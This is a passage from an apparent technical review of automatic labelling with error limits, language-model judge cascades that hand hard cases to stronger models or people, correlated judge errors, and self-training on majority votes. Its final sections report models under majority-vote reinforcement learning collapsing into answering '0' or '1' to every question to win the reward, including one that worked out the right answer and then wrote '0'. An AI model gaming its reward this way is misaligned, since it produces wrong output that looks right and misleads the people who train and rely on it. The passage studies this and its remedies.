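where *α* is the error limit and *n* is the size of the checked sample. It accepts the *j* labels with the smallest p-values.

Take a checked sample of 100 items, 20 of them wrong, and a limit of 5%. The allowed p-value is then 0.05 × 101/21 × *j*/*m*, or about 0.24 × *j*/*m*. Suppose there are 1,000 new labels:

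| Known mistakes with lower uncertainty | New labels | Range of p-values | Labels so far (*j*) | Allowed p-value at *j* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 to 0.048 | 500 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 150 | 0.048 to 0.095 | 650 | 0.156 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.095 to 0.143 | 710 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.143 to 0.190 | 740 | 0.178 |
| 4 or more | 260 | above 0.190 | 1,000 | 0.240 |

All the labels in the top three rows pass. In the fourth row, the p-values rise above the allowed value at about 0.176, so only some of those labels pass. The method accepts about 730 labels and sends the other 270 to a person or a stronger model.

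### Why the error limit holds

If the checked sample and the new items come from the same source, a wrong new label differs from the 20 known mistakes only in that nobody has found it yet. When all 21 are ranked by uncertainty, it is equally likely to be in any position, so its p-value is below 0.176 only 17.6% of the time.

The checked sample also implies that about 21/101, or 20.8%, of the 1,000 labels are wrong, which is about 208 labels. We can therefore expect the method to accept about 0.176 × 208 ≈ 36.6 wrong labels, which is 5% of 730. The selection rule accepts as many labels as it can while keeping the estimated error rate within the limit.

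The full proof starts from the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a 1995 method for running many statistical tests at once. If *π* is the share of new labels that are wrong, that procedure keeps the average accepted error rate at or below *π* × *α*. This is stricter than the user asked for, so Huang and colleagues relax it by the factor (*n* + 1) / (*n*₀ + 1), which estimates 1/*π*. Averaged over all possible checked samples, *π* times this factor is exactly

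1 − (1 − *π*)^(*n* + 1).

This is always below 1, so the average accepted error rate never exceeds *α*. The p-values aren't independent, because they all use the same known mistakes, but earlier research had shown that the procedure is still valid under this kind of dependence.

Without the factor, the procedure in the example would allow a p-value of at most 0.025 at *j* = 500, where the actual value is 0.048, and it would accept almost nothing.

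### How many labels it accepts in practice

Huang and colleagues tested the method on photographs, exam questions, maths problems and programming tasks, repeating each test 1,000 times. The last column shows the best of three other selection rules using the same p-values:

| Test and model | Error limit | Error rate if all accepted | Accepted error rate | Share of right labels accepted | Best other rule |
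|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-L5, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5% | 5.96% | 4.72% | 51.4% | 0.04% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5% | 5.20% | 4.73% | 95.3% | 43.1% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 10% | 22.9% | 9.98% | 84.9% | 80.7% |
| Medical exam questions, Qwen3-32B | 10% | 33.4% | 9.93% | 51.7% | 34.4% |

On MATH-L5, a set of 721 hard maths problems, they also compared it to selection with guaranteed risk, an older method for limiting errors. That method had an error rate of 11.32%, more than twice the limit. But it accepted only 1.16% of the answers, about five per run, so a single mistake had a large effect on that rate.

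The maths results are less impressive than they look, because the models' error rates were already close to the limit. On MATH-500, accepting every answer would have given an error rate of 5.20%. On MATH-L5, the method accepted 51.4% of the right answers and 51.3% of all answers, so the uncertainty score hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The photographs and exam questions are a harder test, because the method had to cut the error rate by more than half. It kept the rate just under the limit on both.

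Coverage depends heavily on the score. For another model on MATH-L5, Huang and colleagues replaced the original score with the level of agreement among several answers to the same question. With the error rate limited to 2.5%, the share of right answers accepted rose from 27% to 95%. Part of the gain came from better answers, since taking the most common answer cut the model's own error rate from 8.9% to 6.2%.

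### Probably approximately correct labels

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, offer a different guarantee. Experts label every item that the model doesn't, and the limit applies to the finished dataset, including the experts' labels. The user also chooses how certain to be, for example 95%, that the dataset meets the limit.

Suppose experts check 1,000 random photographs from a large collection. For each possible cutoff, the program counts the photographs that the model would label wrongly if it labelled everything below that level of uncertainty. It divides by all 1,000 and adds an allowance for chance, which in the simplest version is 1.645 standard errors:

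| Share labelled by the model | Wrong model labels in the sample | Estimated error rate of the dataset | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 42 | 4.2% | 5.2% |

With a 5% limit, the model can label the 60% of photographs where its confidence is highest, but not 65%. About 5.8% of its labels will be wrong (3.5 out of 60), but the experts' labels bring the error rate for the whole dataset down to 3.5%. The limit applies only to the whole dataset, so it doesn't guarantee an error rate below 5% for someone who trains on the model's labels alone. When Huang and colleagues used this method with a weak image classifier and a 5% limit, 12.9% of the accepted labels were wrong.

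Trying many cutoffs adds no risk. As the model labels more of the dataset, the number of wrong labels cannot fall, so there is one point at which the true error rate first exceeds 5%. The program can label past that point only if the upper limit there is wrongly below 5%, which happens at most 5% of the time. This argument does not apply to the accepted error rate, which can fall as well as rise when the threshold changes.

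Candès and colleagues tested the method with a 5% limit and 95% certainty:

| Task and model | Error rate of the model alone | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles, GPT-4o | 37.7% | 14% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming, GPT-4o | 24.8% | 28% |
| Misinformation, GPT-4o | 18.6% | 18% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 60% |

In each case, at least 95% of the runs met the limit. A fixed rule that accepted labels with less than 10% uncertainty gave an error rate of 10.1% on global warming and 7.1% on misinformation. On political bias, the rule met the limit and saved more expert labels (18%), but a user could not have known in advance that it would meet the limit.

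The method can also combine models, using a small program called a router to choose which model labels each article. Candès and colleagues trained the router to reduce the number of expert labels rather than to pick the most accurate model. A model that is always right but always has high uncertainty doesn't reduce that number, because all its labels go to the experts.

On political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, while the router saved 42%. Some of this gain may not come from combining the models, because the researchers trained a new uncertainty score together with the router but used each model's stated confidence when testing it alone. They didn't report results for a single model with a similarly trained score.

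### What an average guarantee allows

Conformal Labeling limits the average error rate over many repetitions, but most users run it once. Huang and colleagues measured how single runs varied on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with a limit of 10%:

| Checked sample | Runs above the limit | Error rate exceeded in one run out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 46% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 11.4% |

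A larger sample reduces the amount by which a run may exceed the limit, but not the chance that it will. A user who needs to be confident about a single dataset could set a lower limit or choose a method that gives a probability of exceeding it.

The average also weights every run equally, however few labels the run accepts. On MATH-L5, the published averages imply that about 5.7% of the answers accepted across the DeepSeek model's 1,000 runs were wrong, although the average error rate per run was 4.72%. Runs that accepted few answers must have had lower error rates than those that accepted many.

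In the extreme case where the checked sample contains no mistakes, the p-values are purely random, and with a 5% limit, 19 correct labels are enough for the rule to accept everything. A model that is wrong 20% of the time would pass this test 1.4% of the time. The guarantee still holds because such cases are rare enough to keep the average error rate within the limit.

None of these methods guarantees anything about an individual label or a particular group. A low overall error rate can hide a much higher one in a small group, as with the banded mongooses in Gorongosa. On MMLU, the error rate for questions about machine learning exceeded the limit even though the overall rate didn't.

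Huang and colleagues fixed this by running the method separately for each subject. Every group then needs its own checked sample, and users have to know which group an item belongs to before labelling it. They can know the exam subject or camera in advance, but not an animal's true species.

### When the checked sample no longer matches

The proof for Conformal Labeling assumes that the checked sample and the new items come from the same source. Drawing the sample at random from the collection ensures this, but reusing last year's sample does not. Huang and colleagues tested a mismatch by checking ordinary ImageNet photographs and then labelling artificially brightened ones. With a 5% limit, the error rate was between 5.6% and 5.9%, and with a 10% limit it was about 11.7%. These excesses are small given that the brightest images cut the classifier's accuracy from 73% to 53%, but other kinds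 of change could raise the error rate more.

Candès and colleagues make no assumption about where the data come from, because their guarantee covers only the collection they sample. It doesn't cover photographs that arrive later. Both methods also treat the experts' labels as correct.

### Why the threshold has to be set again each round

Retraining changes the model's mistakes and its confidence, so a threshold chosen for the old model may not suit the new one. Ground Truth therefore finds a new threshold in every round. But the combined dataset may still exceed its error limit, even if every round meets its own limit on average.

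Suppose that in each round, a system is equally likely to accept 10 labels with none wrong or 1,000 labels with 10% wrong. Its average error rate per round is 5%. After two independent rounds, the combined error rate is 0% a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it is about 10%, because at least one round is large and the large rounds supply nearly all the labels. The average combined error rate is therefore about 7.5%.

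Huang and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they used Conformal Labeling to choose the thresholds in a repeated process on handwritten digits. The error rate was 5.61%, above the 5% limit, and coverage was 94%. Colander's own thresholds, which include a safety margin, gave an error rate of 3.45% and coverage of 84%. In a single round on MATH-500, however, both methods stayed within the limit, and Conformal Labeling accepted 95% of the correct answers while Colander accepted 38%.

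In self-training, confirmation bias raises the model's confidence in the pseudo-labels it has trained on. Its confidence in the checked items, which it never trained on, doesn't rise in the same way. The checked sample therefore makes the model's labels for the pool look more accurate than they are, even if the sample was drawn at random from the same collection. A user can avoid this by applying each new threshold only to items the model hasn't trained on.

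Huang and colleagues tested one round of self-training on artificial data with ten classes. They trained three types of classifier on 2,000 labelled examples, used another 2,000 as the checked sample, and accepted between 4,000 and 6,100 pseudo-labels with a 10% limit on the error rate. Retraining with the pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 64.9% to 69.6% for one classifier, 65.7% to 68.3% for another, and 59.8% to 60.1% for the third. They didn't test the obvious alternative of adding the 2,000 checked examples to the training set, which would have doubled the number of human labels in it and might have helped just as much.

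## Language-model judges that pass hard cases to a stronger model or a person

Many of the labels used to train language models now come from other language models. A model called a judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Developers often use these verdicts to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train another language model to get high scores. A wrong verdict is therefore a wrong pseudo-label, and its effects spread in the same way. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, give the example of a judge that favours long answers and so biases the model trained on its verdicts towards length.

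A system can use a checked sample to set a judge's acceptance threshold, as in automatic labelling with an error limit. It can then send verdicts that fall below the threshold to a more expensive model and, if that model's confidence is also low, to a person.

### Simulating several annotators

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a cascade of this kind for comparing answers. They first found that the usual confidence scores were too high. In one test, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72% of comparisons, but its confidence and accuracy differed by 22 percentage points on average.

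Their alternative, simulated annotators, imitates the practice of asking several people:

1. Take five annotators and five examples of each one's choices.
2. Ask the judge about the new comparison five times, each time with a different annotator's examples in the prompt.
3. Average the five probabilities for each answer. The higher average is the confidence.

If the five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the confidence in A is their mean, 0.68. Any one of the first three prompts alone would have given a confidence of at least 0.85.

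This cut GPT-4-turbo's average gap from 22 points to 9.5, and from 20 to 4 on summaries. When the examples had random labels instead of real preferences, the gaps still fell to 11 and 8 points, so much of the benefit probably came from averaging over different prompts.

### A threshold with a guarantee

To set a judge's threshold, the program compares its verdicts with human preferences on a checked sample of 500 comparisons. It starts with a very strict threshold and counts the verdicts above it, *n*, and the disagreements with people among them, *k*. It then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, which is the largest *R* for which

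P(Bin(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ *δ*.

Here Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of disagreements among *n* verdicts if each verdict has a chance *R* of being a disagreement, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If the upper limit is within the user's limit, the program tries a slightly lower threshold. It stops at the first threshold that fails this test and keeps the last one that passed.

Suppose the user allows 10% disagreement and sets *δ* to 10%. If 100 verdicts are above the threshold, at most 5 of them may disagree with people, and if 200 are above it, at most 14 may disagree.

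Trying many thresholds adds no risk, as with the cutoffs in Candès and colleagues' method, because the program can end with a threshold that breaks the limit only if the first such threshold it tests passes by luck. So with at least 90% certainty, the judge agrees with the human majority on at least 90% of the comparisons it decides. This guarantee is stronger than Conformal Labeling's, which limits only the average error rate over many repetitions.

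### Agreement, coverage and cost

The cascade consisted of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, in order of cost, each with its own threshold. If GPT-4 was also unsure, the cascade gave no verdict. Jung and colleagues tested it on summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, and on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, with a target of 85%. They repeated each test 1,000 times:

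| Method | Summaries: coverage | Runs that met the target | Chatbot Arena: coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the checked sample, no safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

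GPT-4 made 43.5% of the cascade's verdicts on summaries but 17.5% on Chatbot Arena, where GPT-3.5 made most of the verdicts. About 370 of every 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons got no verdict and would have needed a person to judge them.

The saving depends on the target and on the number of simulated annotators. The Chatbot Arena cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison when it used five annotators, and 0.66 times as much when it used one. Coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. The cost per verdict with one annotator was still slightly higher than GPT-4's, because GPT-4 alone decides every comparison. At a target of 80% agreement with people, the cascade with one annotator covered 77.6% of comparisons for about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time.

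When calibrated on answers from some chatbots and used on answers from others, the cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage.

### Asking in both orders

Many judges favour an answer because of its position, such as coming first, and can therefore be confident and wrong. SCOPE has the judge compare each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averages the probabilities. If answer A gets 0.95 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, its average is 0.65, so the verdict is uncertain. SCOPE then converts the average into an entropy, but with two options this ranks verdicts exactly as confidence would, so the improvement comes from the averaging.

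With the model Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, this score gave a right verdict higher confidence than a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for simulated annotators. It also needs two prompts instead of five. But it corrects only for the order of the answers, so a judge that favours long answers will still favour them in either position.

SCOPE then picks the loosest threshold at which the checked sample satisfies

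wrong verdicts ≤ *α* × accepted verdicts − 1,

where *α* is the error limit. With a 10% limit and 200 accepted verdicts, this allows 19 mistakes, while the test in *Trust or Escalate* allows 14. These are some of the results with a 10% limit:

| Test | Judge | Error rate without a threshold | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
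| RewardBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.3% | 59.4% | 9.9% |
| RewardBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 13.4% | 93.5% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.9% | 43.0% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama-3.1-70B | 19.8% | 58.3% | 9.9% |

These error rates are averages over 1,000 runs, and single runs can exceed the limit. Drawing the checked and new comparisons from the same source does not guarantee that the overall error rate stays within the limit, although Badshah and colleagues state a theorem that it does. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time whatever its confidence, so no threshold can meet a 10% limit. In about one checked sample in nine, the ten most confident verdicts will all be correct. That satisfies the rule, but 20% of the new verdicts it then accepts will be wrong. The method therefore needs a score that separates correct verdicts from wrong ones, as the score did in these tests.

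### Searching the web before giving up

Sometimes a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the same three researchers had judges decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. If the judge is unsure, the program searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again, applying a second threshold. If the judge is still unsure, the program marks the answer for human review, though nobody did this review in the experiments.

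With a 20% error limit, when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, searching raised its coverage from 7% to 82% on one set of questions and from 5% to 74% on another. When it judged answers from the larger Llama-3.1-70B, coverage on the same two sets rose only to 47%. With a 5% limit, no judge covered more than 21% of any set, and many covered almost nothing.

The search increased the judge's uncertainty on 14% to 29% of answers, and the second threshold is meant to catch these cases. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later, many of the top results had changed, but the error rates stayed below the limits.

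Two details weaken the evidence. First, the proof covers a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the program searches many pairs for the best one. The researchers also offer a stricter version that corrects for this. Second, the labels treated as correct in the main results came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer.

### A small model, a large model and a person

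Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, include the person in the design. Their cascade answers multiple-choice questions instead of judging answers, and it makes two kinds of decision, one based on confidence and one on uncertainty:

1. The small model answers. If the uncertainty is too high, the question goes to a person.
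2. Otherwise, if the confidence is high enough, the system accepts the answer.
3. If not, the large model answers, and the system accepts this answer unless its uncertainty is too high. In that case a person decides.

The program asks a model whether the answer is correct and calculates P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). It then calibrates this score on 100 checked questions to estimate the chance that the answer is right, which is the confidence, and the standard deviation of that estimate, which is the uncertainty.

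Low uncertainty doesn't mean that the answer is probably right. If the checked questions show clearly that answers with a certain score are right half the time, the confidence is 50% but the uncertainty is low. The cascade would accept such an answer from the large model.

The cost of a call is

model size × (tokens read + 5 × tokens written),

where the size is in billions of parameters and a token is a word or part of one. Suppose a question has 200 tokens and an answer has 300. An answer costs 1,700 from a model with 1 billion parameters and 13,600 from one with 8 billion. For the large model to check the small one's answer costs only 8 × (500 + 5) = 4,040, because it reads a lot and writes one word.

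This check was worth its cost on easier questions. On two sets of school science questions, the cascade gained 118% and 38% more accuracy per unit of extra cost than switching entirely to the large model would have. On two sets of medical exam questions, it had no measurable advantage. When the small model checked its own answers, the cascade had no measurable advantage on any of the four sets.

The system also adjusts its thresholds as it runs, to reduce

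P(wrong answer accepted) + *λ*₁ × average cost + *λ*₂ × P(question goes to a person).

Fanconi and van der Schaar set *λ*₂ to 0.1, so a referral counts as a tenth of an error. If we ignore the cost of the models, Chow's rule then sends every question with confidence below 90% to a person.

When a question goes to a person, the system adds the correct answer to its data. A simulation with 1,000 questions used the dataset's answers in place of a person's. The cascade had a lower total of errors and costs than either model alone on three of the four datasets. A later version, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, adds a fifth dataset and reports better results than single models in most cases.

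The feedback covers only the questions that the system passes on, so it can't correct confident mistakes. The formula for adjusting the thresholds also uses the models' calibrated confidence in place of their actual accuracy, so it would favour an overconfident model.

### Stronger judges can share the weaker ones' errors

Passing a case to a stronger model helps less if both models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the wrong options. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when the models came from different companies.

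The researchers also used some models as judges by treating their answers as the answer key. Every judge gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself, because a wrong answer that both models gave counted as right. It also scored more accurate models too low, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of judges gains from its size. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, they are worth about

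*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

independent votes. For nine judges from seven companies, *φ* was 0.39 on one task, which gives 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. The first three tasks below test reasoning about short texts and have 100 human labels per item, while the last asks which of two answers is better:

| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Best single judge |
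|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different companies.

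Other tests give similar figures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models was right. A panel can still be useful, since choosing the best judge requires human labels and the best judge doesn't always beat the panel. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked product labels were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any single configuration.

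### Are the shared errors just hard questions?

Models could also be wrong on the same questions simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two judges are each wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Each judge is then wrong on 25% of all questions. Both are wrong on 10.25%, compared with 6.25% if their errors were independent overall, and the correlation between their errors is 0.21.

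Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers. When they estimated a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

But the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. If all the models share a misconception, the question is rated as hard and the misconception doesn't show up in the results. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation, but a correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that they can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, although questions that are easy for people may still be hard for models. Difficulty measured this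 way explained only 7% to 34% of the gap between the panels and independent judges on the tasks he tested.

A system that accepts labels when its judges agree will accept the same wrong labels whether they erred because the question was hard or because they share a misconception. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because the judges may be less confident on a harder question but can remain confident when they share a misconception.

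*Trust or Escalate* sets its thresholds by counting the judges' disagreements with people, so its guarantee holds even if the judges' errors are correlated. If a stronger judge repeats a weaker one's mistakes, the cascade needs stricter thresholds, so coverage falls. In such cases, a web search may help more than a stronger model because it adds evidence that neither model had.

### Agreement with people is not correctness

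Jung and colleagues' guarantee covers agreement with the majority of annotators, so a judge that picks a persuasive but false answer counts as right if most annotators prefer it. An average of 90% of annotators chose the majority's answer on the comparisons that the cascade decided, compared with 82% on those it left undecided. The cascade therefore tends to leave undecided the questions that people also find debatable, and one more person's answer may not settle them.

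Choosing judges by their agreement with people can also remove a minority view. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared language-model judges with three examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. On a point the marking rules left open, one examiner gave an essay 1 mark and the others gave it 7 and 8. Three language-model judges gave it 5.5 to 6. A judge that followed the strict examiner's reading would agree less with the panel's average, so selecting by agreement would exclude it, even if that reading were legally correct. More capable models were no closer to the strict reading.

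The problem is smaller when the question is narrow. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a judge only had to decide whether an AI agent had declined to carry out a task. After the researchers corrected its instructions over several rounds, the judge's answer differed from the majority of three people on 4 of 200 responses.

Some verdicts can be tested without human opinion. The judge in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) predicts which of two designs will win a randomised experiment, and the result is the true label. The experiment can reveal errors that comparing the judge with a human labeller would miss, such as a wrong belief about users that both share.

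## Language models trained on their own majority vote

Some systems use no expert, unlike a cascade of judges, which can leave its hardest cases to a person. They treat agreement among a model's own answers as evidence that the answer is right. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, then trains the model to give that answer. These systems usually have no acceptance threshold, so even a narrow majority produces a label.

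### The reward for agreeing with the majority

For a response *y* to a question, the reward is

*r*(*y*) = 1 if answer(*y*) = majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

Only the final answer counts, so two responses with different reasoning can agree. The training algorithm raises the probability of responses whose reward is above the average for the same question and lowers the probability of those whose reward is below it.

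Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. The last two columns show the reward minus the average, first with the majority vote as the label and then with the true answer:

| Question | Answer | Responses | Majority vote | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (right) | 6 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 24 | 5 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 30 (right) | 4 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
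| 2 | 36 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The majority vote trains the model on question 1 exactly as an answer key would, but on question 2 it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, 24.

### Early gains without any labels

Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning in 2025. Their method rewards a model for matching its own majority answer, and trains it on the same unlabelled questions that it then has to answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites one of the method's results on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The majority among 64 answers from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% afterwards. After training, single answers were also right more often than the original majority.

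In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gains carry over to new questions. They trained the same model on three collections of maths problems and tested it on recent competition problems it had not trained on. At each step, the model answered each of 16 problems 32 times.

The model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training, whichever of the three collections it trained on. On two of them, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on the true answers. On DAPO, the hardest collection, with 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of the final accuracy that training on the true answers gave.

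### How agreement rose while accuracy fell

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model. The reward jumped at the same point because the model had begun to agree with itself much more often. After 1,200 steps, the model produced incoherent text followed by the final answer "1", whatever the question. Training on an easier collection also led to a collapse when it continued beyond two passes through the data.

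Under the reward formula, a model that always answers "1" earns the full reward on every question because it always agrees with its own majority. No other behaviour can earn more, and this one may be easier to learn than solving hard problems.

A wrong majority can also grow on a single question. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer and *q* the probability of some other answer. If training changed only the model's answers to this question, each step would raise the majority answer's raw score in proportion to *p* × (1 − *p*) and lower the other answer's in proportion to *p* × *q*. In question 2, the model starts with probabilities of 50% for 24, 40% for the right answer, 30, and 10% for 36. With the constant of proportionality set to 1, the probability of 30 falls to 31% after one step and 11% after five, while the probability of 24 rises to 84% after five.

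On this view, majority voting can only make a model more certain of the answer it already prefers. Wilson and colleagues attribute the argument partly to *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which also warns that a model could earn the reward by answering "0" to every maths problem.

### A model that worked out the answer and then wrote 0

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

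They printed two of the model's responses from step 846. One question was how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength. The model correctly calculated that this takes 0.2 moles of sugar at 342 grams per mole, or 68.4 grams, but then gave "0" as its final answer. The other question was about the maximum speed of a wheel. The model derived the right formula and again answered "0". Both responses earned the full reward because all the other responses to each question also ended in "0".

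The model may still have been able to solve the problems. The reward does not depend on the reasoning, so the model received no penalty for writing a final answer that contradicted it.

The method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* therefore rewards the reasoning as well. After each step of a response, the program measures how likely the model would be to give each candidate answer if it stopped there. A response scores well if its final answer is the most likely candidate from an early step onward. This should penalise a response whose reasoning leads to 68.4 but whose final answer is "0". But if every response ends in "0", there is no other candidate to compare it with, so the method also needs a reward for varied reasoning. On MATH-500, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 63.6% to 68.2%. Test-time reinforcement learning reached 67.8% in the same comparison, a difference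 of two problems.

Whether a model collapses seems to depend on what it learned beforehand. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, majority voting worked only for models specialised in mathematics. The researchers could make the method work for a small Llama model by first training the model on 43,500 maths problems with fully written-out reasoning. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. The gains were largest when the model had also been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

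### Stopping early, fixing the labels and choosing easier questions

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** They tested the model regularly on 1% of the problems, about 174, for which they had the true answers, and stopped at the peak. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small checked sample was enough.
- **Fixed labels.** They took the majority answers of the original model and never updated them. The model can't earn more by changing its habits to suit the vote, because the vote is already over. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was similar to the best that updated labels had given.
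- **Easier questions.** They kept only the third of the problems on which the original model agreed with itself most, which requires no true answers. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes through the data and was comparable to training on the whole of DAPO with true answers.

The last remedy works like an acceptance threshold on the size of the majority. It may also prevent collapse because agreement on these problems quickly rose to about 90%, which left the model little reward to gain by cheating. The researchers note that collapse could still happen with longer training.

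### Co-rewarding: comparing answers to rephrased questions

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea behind co-training. A second language model rephrases every question, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. A mistake caused by the wording of one version is then rewarded only if it also appears in the answers to the other.

Another version of the method takes the labels from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes slowly. After each training step, the program updates the teacher's parameters by the rule

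new teacher = *α* × old teacher + (1 − *α*) × current model,

where *α* rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, it takes 69 steps for half of the old teacher to be replaced, and at 0.9999 it takes about 6,900. If the model suddenly starts answering "0", the teacher goes on giving its earlier answers for a while, so the new habit earns nothing.

These are some of the results on test problems, in percent:

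| Training set | Model | Test | True answers | Majority vote | Rephrasing | Slow teacher | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| MATH | Qwen3-8B | AMC | 54.2 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
| DAPO | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 86.6 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| DAPO | Qwen3-8B | AMC | 61.8 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| DAPO | Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 83.6 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 79.2 |

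Rephrasing kept training stable on MATH, but the model still collapsed on DAPO. Rephrasing makes this kind of collapse harder to reach but doesn't rule it out, because a model that answers "0" to both versions of a question still passes the comparison. Training with the slow teacher stayed stable on both datasets.

Much of the benefit of rephrasing may come from having more questions to train on. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen3-8B reached 89.8% accuracy after training with ordinary majority voting on the original questions. Adding the rephrased questions raised accuracy to 93.5%, and exchanging the labels raised it only to 93.7%. Exchanging the labels mattered more on MATH-500, where adding the rephrased questions raised accuracy from 79.8% to 80.2% and exchanging the labels raised it to 81.2%.

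Labels that never change are stable but go out of date. When Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the teacher, accuracy on MATH-500 after training on DAPO fell from 80.6% to 78.0%. Shafayat and colleagues had found no such loss with fixed labels. Updating the teacher slowly is a compromise, since its labels improve with the model but can't follow a sudden change in it.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

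The argument about a single question doesn't explain how test-time reinforcement learning made single answers more accurate than the original majority vote. If training only made a model more certain of its preferred answers, its accuracy could not exceed that of the original majority vote.

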